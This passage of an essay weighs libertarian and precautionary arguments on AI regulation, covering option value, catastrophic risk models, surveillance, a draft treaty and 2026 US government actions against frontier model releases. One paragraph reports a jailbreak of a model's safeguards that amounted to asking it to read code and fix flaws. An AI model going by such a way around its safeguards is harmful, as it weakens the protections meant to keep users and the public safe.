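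With these figures, waiting is better than a permanent release if the chance of danger exceeds about 3.4%, but a permanent release does more harm than good on average only if that chance exceeds 6.7%. Between those two numbers, a regulator that only compared the benefits of release with its harms would approve a product it ought to delay.

The value of waiting also depends on whether the study succeeds. If it might fail, and nobody would release the product without an answer, waiting is worth 9.5 multiplied by the chance of success. If that chance is below about 53%, it is better to release now. Defenders of permissionless innovation can therefore argue that people find out what a general tool does mainly by using it. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who accepts that AI poses serious risks but says the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn".

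The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin give some support for that in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, although they want precautionary rules. They point out that training gives models abilities their designers did not intend, and that researchers keep finding new uses for existing models. For example, a model trained to predict text turned out to play chess, and a laboratory can't test for an ability that nobody has thought of.

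A company can learn from users without giving up control by keeping its AI model on its own servers and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues mention another economic model, in which learning by doing can justify adopting AI faster, provided adoption stays reversible. Publishing the weights makes adoption irreversible, although outside researchers may learn more from published weights than from a model kept on a company's servers.

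### When the worst case dominates

The example fixes the harm at 300, but nobody knows how bad the worst outcome of a new technology could be. This uncertainty can matter more than the best estimate of the harm.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. If each tenfold increase in the size of a loss makes it a hundred times less likely, losses of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion add $100 million, $10 million and $1 million to the expected loss, and the smallest of them accounts for about 90% of the total. If each tenfold increase makes a loss only five times less likely, they add $100 million, $200 million and $400 million, and the amounts keep growing for larger losses. The expected loss then depends almost entirely on the largest loss the analyst includes. Economists say a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes declines this slowly.

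Martin Weitzman argued in "On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change" (2009) that limited data tend to produce fat tails. Scientists don't know exactly how much the planet will warm or how large their own error might be, so they can't rule out extreme warming. Weitzman combined this uncertainty with a standard assumption about how much people suffer as their consumption approaches zero, and found that the expected loss had no upper limit. He called this the dismal theorem. In practice, analysts have to cap the worst case, and their choice of cap determines the answer.

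William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires people to be willing to give up almost everything to avoid even a minute chance of ruin, and they clearly aren't, since they accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road. His objection removes the infinite loss, but a careful estimate of the most likely harm may still be a very poor guide to the expected harm.

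The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the general precautionary principle, tried to turn such reasoning into a rule that governments could use. In "The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle" (2007), he defended a narrower version of the principle. He argued that regulators should take account of the expected cost of even a very unlikely catastrophe, and that it can make sense to pay somewhat more than that for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. Regulators should still count what the precautions cost and choose the cheapest that work. When nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein thought it was sometimes reasonable to pick the option with the least bad worst case.

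Sunstein's rule is closer to Thierer's than you would expect from its name, but Thierer also lists high probability and immediacy among his grounds for precaution. Sunstein would take precautions against a harm that was neither highly probable nor immediate if the possible loss were large enough.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general reason to expect such harms in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom attributed the absence of a black ball so far partly to luck, since nobody knows a discovery's colour before making it.

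He illustrated the point with nuclear weapons, which need uranium or plutonium that only a large industrial effort can produce. Suppose physicists had found instead that anyone could make a bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 800 such people today, and the threat of prison would not deter all of them.

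Bostrom distinguished four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Easy destruction.** A technology lets one person or a small group cause mass destruction, as in the example of the glass bomb.
- **A tempting first strike.** A few powerful states could do enormous damage and have an incentive to do so, perhaps because whoever attacks first can escape retaliation.
- **Many small harms.** Huge numbers of people each gain from doing something slightly damaging, and the total is devastating. Unpatched computers are a mild version.
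- **Hidden danger.** A discovery looks safe, and people set off a disaster without meaning to.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if invention continues, some technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing acts that nearly everybody opposes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all countries to cooperate, and human motives are so varied that some people would cause destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. He considered how to address the first two of these problems through far-reaching surveillance and global government.

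The hypothesis challenges the libertarian expectation that punishment and private precautions will always be enough, but it can't justify restricting a given program because it doesn't identify any particular black ball. The case for restricting an open-weight model depends on whether the model could make mass destruction easy for an ordinary person, or whether the need for materials and laboratory skill would still stop nearly everyone.

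The record so far offers some reassurance. Bostrom counted as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Most people would survive an event at that threshold and remember it, so the absence of one since the industrial revolution is real evidence. Bostrom's urn metaphor also makes discoveries look more independent than they are. A faster way to make vaccines can turn a black ball grey, if the vaccines arrive in time. But the historical record is weaker evidence about destructive tools that run on a home computer, because it built up while the most destructive tools needed a government's budget.

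### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nearly every developer is careful, a permissionless system lets the least careful one decide for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). In their example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus, and each must decide whether to publish. All of them mean well, but each may misjudge the balance of benefits and dangers, and it takes only one of them to make the information public.

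Suppose ten developers could each release the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that none of them releases it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one does is about 65%. With fifty developers, it is more than 99%. To keep the chance of a release at 10%, each of the ten would have to reduce their error rate to about 1%.

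This calculation overstates the risk if developers share evidence and talk to one another, because they are then more likely to make the same mistakes. If all ten rely on the same safety test, the chance of a wrongful release is close to 10% again. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore recommended that people in this position compare their reasons with others' or defer to the group's judgement.

A libertarian can apply the same calculation to regulators. If ten agencies can each veto a useful product, and each has a 10% chance of vetoing it wrongly, people have only a 35% chance of getting it. The curse therefore counts against letting any one developer or official make an irreversible decision for everyone. It matters less for software that can be withdrawn, because others can persuade or compel the developer to correct the mistake.

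### What the economic models assume and conclude

Economists have built several models of how fast a society should adopt a technology such as AI when it might cause a disaster. Their conclusions differ widely, mostly because of differences in a few assumptions about learning, reversibility and the value of wealth.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is the clearest application of option value. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the better the technology is, the more damage it does. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society becomes more optimistic as it waits.

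The best policy is to adopt slowly, starting with the least dangerous sectors, and to speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this by assuming a 20% chance of a disaster that would arrive after 20 years on average and do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. They also assumed a 50% chance that a sector could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes around 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

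A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage it could do would exceed its output. One reason is that its potential for damage grows along with its benefits. The other is that most of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices only a small share of them. For smaller damage, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that private firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. The ideal remedy is a tax that differs by sector. In their slower-growth example, the initial tax is about 71% of output for a sector that would do damage worth three times its output and whose firms would bear a third of that damage. A uniform tax usually can't get sectors to adopt in the right order, because the sectors most dangerous to society may not be the most dangerous to their own firms. Temporarily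 banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors would still be better than doing nothing.

A critic could fairly say that little is lost by waiting in the illustration, because the old and new technologies start out equally good and, in the slower case, the new one pulls ahead by only 0.6 percentage points a year. If AI is already much better than what it replaces, the same formula implies that it should be adopted sooner. The model also assumes that society learns just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, which defenders of trial and error would dispute. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that some experimentation may be worthwhile if early use teaches people about safety. A developer who publishes weights can't release them to farmers and withhold them from hackers, so the policy that follows from Acemoglu and Lensman's model, gradual adoption by sector, is impossible for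 published weights.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He started from the value that US policymakers place on a life, which implies that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and adds a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is worth 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to go ahead. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12% and it makes sense to stop immediately.

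How long people should keep using the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. Jones finds it more plausible that wellbeing has a ceiling. In that case, they should stop after four and a half years at most, accepting a total risk of 4% or less.

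Jones then considered a one-time gamble in which society adopts AI and either everyone dies or growth accelerates. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. A higher number in the first column means the value of extra wealth falls faster as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited wealth at once | Growth of 10%, and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
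| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row shows why unlimited wealth makes so little difference. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula puts an average American's wellbeing at 6 today and at 7 with infinite consumption. That gain is worth at most a one in seven chance of death. Ordinary growth would bring part of it anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%. The benefit of longer lives isn't capped in the same way, so an AI that halved death rates could justify a risk of more than one in four.

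Jones (2025) asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* what it would be worth paying to make AI safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of national output every year, depending on how much the spending reduced the risk. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

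Most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1% of output a year, even if people care nothing about future generations. Stanford GSB (2026) put that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. A libertarian may dislike the taxes, but this conclusion supports paying for safety research and doesn't require a ban or licence.

Guerreiro and colleagues view early use more favourably than Acemoglu and Lensman do, because testing with a limited number of users produces information. They recommend such a test before approval. Developers would often run one voluntarily, but on too many people, because they ignore most of the harm to outsiders. Having the regulator set the size of the test works even if the developer couldn't pay for the damage, whereas taxes would fail.

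That result assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a test on 1% of the population does 1% of the damage. The assumption is reasonable for misleading news or addictive apps, but not for a pandemic that one user could start or model weights that one tester could leak.

### Doubts about the probabilities

All these calculations start from a probability of disaster, and critics deny that anyone has a usable one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most thorough case in "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Human extinction through AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor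 regard as guesswork expressed in numbers.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much, because rare events provide too few chances to test a forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. That outcome had a 37% chance by the first forecaster's estimates and a 90% chance by the second's, so it is weak evidence of which forecaster was right. Narayanan and Kapoor added that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, an argument that should appeal to libertarians.

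Unreliable estimates do not show that the risk is low. Someone who has no idea whether it is 0.1% or 10% has more to gain from finding out than someone who is sure that it is 1%, so doubt can increase the option value of waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that waiting helps only if research is likely to settle the question, and that it may otherwise go on forever. They prefer policies that make sense at almost any probability, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

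Broughel wrote in 2023 that existential risks from AI were still hypothetical, that regulators should have to demonstrate a problem empirically, and that there would presumably be early signs before any apocalypse. But he accepted strict oversight for risks that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on these doubts:

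- The Forecasting Research Institute went back to its 2022 tournament and checked the questions that time had settled. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. They had expected a system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and 2035 respectively, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. People's accuracy on such questions had little relation to how high they put the risk of extinction.
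- In another of the institute's studies, published in July 2025, the typical expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected that after 2030, but the institute found that a model had already done it by April 2025.
- The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by a large group of independent experts, noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

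The evidence on forecasting supports Narayanan and Kapoor about the quality of the estimates, although the forecasters erred by expecting too little of AI. The findings on biology weaken Broughel's claim that the problem is hypothetical, because they concern the danger he named, but they don't show that the danger is likely. A model that answers a virologist's questions doesn't provide a laboratory or the manual skill to work in one, and a company's inability to rule out a danger doesn't show that the danger exists.

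### Objections that accept the probabilities

Other critics argue that even if the risk is as large as its believers say, it does not justify strict rules. Broughel warns against "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. However unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the stranger can promise one large enough to outweigh his doubt, so anyone who always follows expected value can be robbed this way. Broughel argues that the same reasoning can make any expense appear worthwhile if it might reduce even the remotest chance of human extinction. He would therefore set the cost-benefit calculation aside and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed rule would solve it.

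He is right that expected value is unreliable when probabilities are tiny and the stakes have no limit, which was also the problem with Weitzman's theorem. But the objection applies only to tiny probabilities. In the example with 300 of harm, waiting was the better choice at any risk above 3.4%, and people buy fire insurance against smaller risks than that. Jones reached his cautious results while capping wellbeing and discounting the future, which keeps the stakes finite. The mugging objection is fair from someone who thinks the risk from a particular model is one in a billion, but someone who thinks it is 1% needs another reason to ignore it.

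One such reason is that more people would die if AI were delayed. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would halve the death rate, each year without it means about 30 million more deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so by this count a year's delay is justified only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. Many proposed rules could not plausibly achieve that. Caring about future generations doesn't necessarily favour caution either, since they would live longer too. When Jones placed more weight on the future and assumed AI would halve death rates, the acceptable risk of extinction rose to about 91%.

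This objection is better than the one about mugging, because it counts deaths on both sides. But it assumes that AI would halve death rates, which is no better supported than the forecasts of disaster. Jones's high figures also compare using AI with never using it, so they don't show that a few years of testing would be a mistake. Jones himself notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be reduced.

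Sunstein made the broadest objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the general precautionary principle forbids every course of action. If a government must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, it cannot allow a new drug, which could have unknown side effects, or ban it, since patients could die without it. Broughel gives the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, European rules on modified crops delayed it by as much as ten years, and the deaths from that deficiency in the meantime were also irreversible. He adds that a pause in AI development might restrain only conscientious developers and let hostile states or criminals take the lead.

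A defender of precaution can answer this by arguing that a ban is easier to undo than a publication. A legislature can repeal a ban next year, and the developer can then publish the same weights, but no one can recall weights that are already published. The difference is one of degree, since agencies and the firms they protect often defend a rule long after its purpose has gone. Still, this is a better answer than pointing to the size of the worst case, because critics can describe a terrible worst case for restrictions too, such as a pandemic that a delayed AI system would have stopped.

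Broughel prefers resilience, meaning that markets should be left to make society richer and so better able to handle whatever goes wrong. He compared it with prevention in eight scenarios for human-level AI and found that resilience was clearly better in four and prevention in none. But in three of those four, such AI is impossible, harmless, or only moderately dangerous with no workable remedy. In the fourth, the risk is existential and no remedy works. Counting scenarios also treats them as equally likely and equally serious. Wealth helps people rebuild after a flood or a cyberattack, but it helps much less against a disaster that few people survive. Against that kind of disaster, society has to rely mainly on prevention, if any form of it is feasible and has tolerable drawbacks.

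## The costs of enforcement: surveillance, concentrated power and capture

Efforts to prevent a disaster can also harm people who never agreed to them. A government that looks for dangerous projects by watching everyone harms millions of people who were never going to build one, and it could use the same powers to stay in office for good. Libertarians can therefore accept the economists' reasoning about irreversible harm and apply it to the regulator.

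In the release example, waiting was worth 9.5 and a permanent release was worth 5. Suppose making everyone wait requires new government powers, and there is a 10% chance that the government never gives them up, causing a loss of 100. The expected loss from those powers is 10, so the value of waiting falls from 9.5 to −0.5, and releasing at once becomes the better choice.

With these figures, waiting is still better if the chance of permanent control is below 4.5%. But governments also take emergency powers after disasters, so releasing carries some of the same danger. If a dangerous release had a 50% chance of provoking permanent controls, releasing would be worth 2.5 less, and the threshold would rise to 7%.

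### Is 10% a reasonable number?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government grows in every crisis and then shrinks only partway back. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. But the government gave up most of its export limits on encryption in 2000, and in 2015 Congress stopped the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

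In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. Caplan admits that these are guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints about forecasts of extinction apply equally to them. They still suggest which restrictions a libertarian should fear most. A world authority with the power to stop AI research might justify a figure of 10%. A rule that makes a few companies in one country test their models leaves the number of countries unchanged, and with a 0.1% chance of permanent control, waiting is still worth 9.4.

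The figure of 100 for the harm is as arbitrary as the probability. For anyone who thinks permanent tyranny would be a hundred times worse than that, even a 0.1% chance of it could decide the question. But this is Pascal's mugging again, and critics who reject that reasoning when it favors regulating AI can't consistently use it to oppose regulation.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom asked what it would take to survive if a technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction. Punishing people afterwards would be useless, so the police would have to stop nearly every attempt. He imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send a police unit. Bostrom estimated that at about $140 a year per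 person, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of its output. For today's 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $1.15 trillion a year, or roughly 1% of world output at market prices.

Bostrom argued that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to want such monitoring, and that the reason is only as strong as the hypothesis is likely. He did not recommend building the system, though critics sometimes quote this passage as a proposal. He also warned that despots could use it to crush every rebellion, that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on all of private life, and that political progress might end for good if the wrong ideology captured a world government. Merely building the system, he wrote, would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if its builders never meant to use it that way. As a partial safeguard, he suggested requiring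 several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the data. That would help against a rogue official, but much less against a government strong enough to replace those parties.

Some of this monitoring may happen even if governments refuse to regulate AI. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Dean Ball pointed out that the US government generally can't wiretap someone without a warrant, but can often acquire data about people in other ways. Officials never had time to read most of this data, and they can use AI to read it.

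### A treaty that would limit research

Controlling AI development takes far less surveillance than Bostrom's panopticon as long as training requires many specialised chips. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to move it to a facility that inspectors monitor.

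At the speeds used earlier, sixteen H100s are about as fast as 64 good gaming cards and would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. The limit would therefore exempt home computers but cover many university laboratories and small companies.

Limits on chips would not be enough for long. If the computation required keeps halving every eight months, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall under the draft treaty's ceiling in about four and a half years. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, which would include work on more efficient training. To enforce this ban, governments would have to monitor what researchers study and write, as well as what hardware they own.

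A treaty doesn't override the First Amendment, which covers explanations of how to train a model. In the nearest US precedent, a federal judge in 1979 stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had printed similar information. The case is discouraging for both sides because the court was willing to restrain speech to prevent a catastrophe, but the restraint didn't keep the information from being published.

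The drafters concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that new methods of developing AI could weaken it.

### Control by states and control by companies

Thierer opposes such plans as futile, because he thinks nations will not give up a capability that their adversaries are pursuing. He also thinks the plans could create existential risks bigger than the ones they address, by provoking hostility between nations, restricting liberty and depriving people of protective technologies. He rejects mass surveillance outright and prefers constant communication between governments, along with informal norms that professional bodies develop.

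Thierer's argument is persuasive about a country that refuses to join. It is weaker if the United States and China both come to fear the technology, since each could then check the other's chips without trusting its promises. He also wants the US government to match its adversaries' capabilities. That would give one of the most powerful states a strong interest in controlling its AI companies, which conflicts with his worry about state power.

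In "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment" (2023), Jeremy Howard, who later co-founded Answer.AI, argued that the more powerful AI becomes, the more dangerous it is to restrict access to it. He was responding to a proposal to regulate the most powerful models, written by researchers who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, so a regulator who wants safety must keep the model itself away from most people and let them use a filtered service at most. The company's staff, the officials who oversee them and any spies who steal the model would still have all of it. Their advantage over everyone else would grow as AI improved, and the model would attract more people who want power for its own sake. Howard expected openness to be safer, because far more people want to protect society than to destroy it.

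He identifies a real danger, and people who believe in catastrophic risk should take it seriously, because a model that could wreck a country's infrastructure would also be useful in a coup. But his argument depends on defenders being able to keep up with attackers. Having a thousand people with the model who want to stop an epidemic doesn't help much if one person with it can start one.

Unregulated development also concentrates power. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and they may keep those models to themselves. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it let only about 50 organisations use the model, and it expanded the number to roughly 200 in June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. No law required Anthropic to limit access, so a private company decided which hospitals, banks and software makers could see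 their weaknesses first. Howard would say that the company should publish the weights, but without a rule nobody can make it do so, and his proposal spreads power only while companies that can afford to train leading models are willing to give them away.

### What the US government did in 2026

Libertarians have long predicted that a government that asks to look at AI models will eventually control them. The US became a test of that prediction in 2026, under a president who had promised light regulation.

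Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a few last-minute calls stopped him, even though the order claimed no mandatory authority. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under that order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

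The largest developers supported Trump's executive order. Anthropic called it an important step, and OpenAI asked the government to make testing mandatory, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also welcomed the order, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials could use their say over partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* repeats his warning and adds that Anthropic was already suing the Defense Department for labelling it a supply chain risk.

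On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to bar foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the 12 June order unprecedented.

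According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but John Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, agreed that weaker models had shown the same vulnerability since October 2025. A month later, the government had still not published its reasons. According to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently helped prompt the letter.

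The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing future models (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic also promised access to models before release and added filters against harmful hacking requests, which would send some routine coding tasks to an older model for some weeks (MeriTalk, *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*).

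Meanwhile, the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. From 26 June, OpenAI sent the government customers' names and the government responded with feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The Next Web (2026) called this the first time an American company had launched a leading model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he objected to "the government picking the customers" but not to extensive safety testing. The public got the model on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

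Libertarians correctly predicted how fast and how arbitrarily officials would act. Without publishing a standard or offering an appeal, officials cut off a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use. Roytburg and Nolan reported Ball's argument that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no firm limits on state power. But the officials relied on export law, which long predates proposals to license AI, so blocking every new AI statute would not have stopped them. A statute that required evidence and a hearing might have stopped them. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process.

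The episodes are weaker evidence for permanent control, since both restrictions ended within three weeks, though a sceptic can reply that they had lasting effects. The government finished designing its voluntary review by 1 August and showed it to selected companies, but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The label goes further than the order's text, because a company may legally decline the review, but a company may not feel free to decline after what happened to Anthropic in June.

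On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this with the June order. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. Leaving enforcement to the companies' own boards suggests that the administration was not set on taking over AI.

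The restrictions also led some customers to look for models that nobody could switch off. Dawn linked the June events to growing interest in open models. It reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The controls began only in June, so lower prices and better rivals probably explain most of that fall.

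### Who lobbied for what

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. People who apply this idea to AI often claim that large developers exaggerate the dangers to get rules that small competitors can't afford. If so, large developers should be lobbying for strict rules.

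AI companies have both supported and opposed regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately asked European officials to weaken the AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz later backed Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

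Companies also tried to make the federal review lighter. The May 2026 draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). OpenAI's call for mandatory testing fits the simple theory of capture better. The Decoder saw in it both a genuine concern for safety and a business interest, since such tests would favour rich companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the US market. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies that use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

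As a group, the large developers have lobbied against binding rules at least as often as for them, and they disagree with one another. Capture can also produce weak rules. In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mostly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities.

Companies can profit from the way officials apply a rule even if they never wanted the rule. The White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out when it previewed its AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked it to publish the text, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. Their complaint is sound whatever the large companies intended, since a developer can't prepare for a test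 it has never seen. Jassy's call is harder to interpret, because Amazon competes with Anthropic in selling models but is also one of its largest investors.

The capture argument is therefore strongest against secret reviews and official discretion. It is weaker against a published rule that exempts small developers, such as SB 1047 with its $100 million threshold, though large companies can still lobby to move the threshold.

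### Giving the state a limited job

In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, written before the June restrictions, Ball calls a state monopoly on advanced AI "the ultimate dystopia". But he thinks the national security agencies will certainly step in once a model can be used as a weapon. He argues that libertarians who deny the danger will gain a little time at best, and then have no say when officials write the rules, so he wants them to define the state's role early and narrowly, with private institutions between the government and the laboratories.

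He had described such institutions in a 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The bodies would compete for clients, so a needlessly strict one might lose business, while a careless one might lose its authorisation.

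California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, follows this design closely. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection against claims for injury and property damage. Private experts would have been in charge of the technical standards, as Ball wants. But his design also requires restraining the federal Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which a state law can't do, so Anthropic would still have had to obey the letter of 12 June even if it had been certified.

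AI certifiers would also have a reason to please the clients who pay them, as credit rating agencies did when they gave top marks to bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The protection from lawsuits also removes the incentive that Weil considers central, when a certifier may have missed something. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models, and it did so without offering this protection, according to Bailey. He also wants the federal government to publish a scale of severity with a fixed response at each level, so that companies know who decides, on what evidence and how to appeal. That would limit officials more directly than a private certifier can.

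### Defence and resilience

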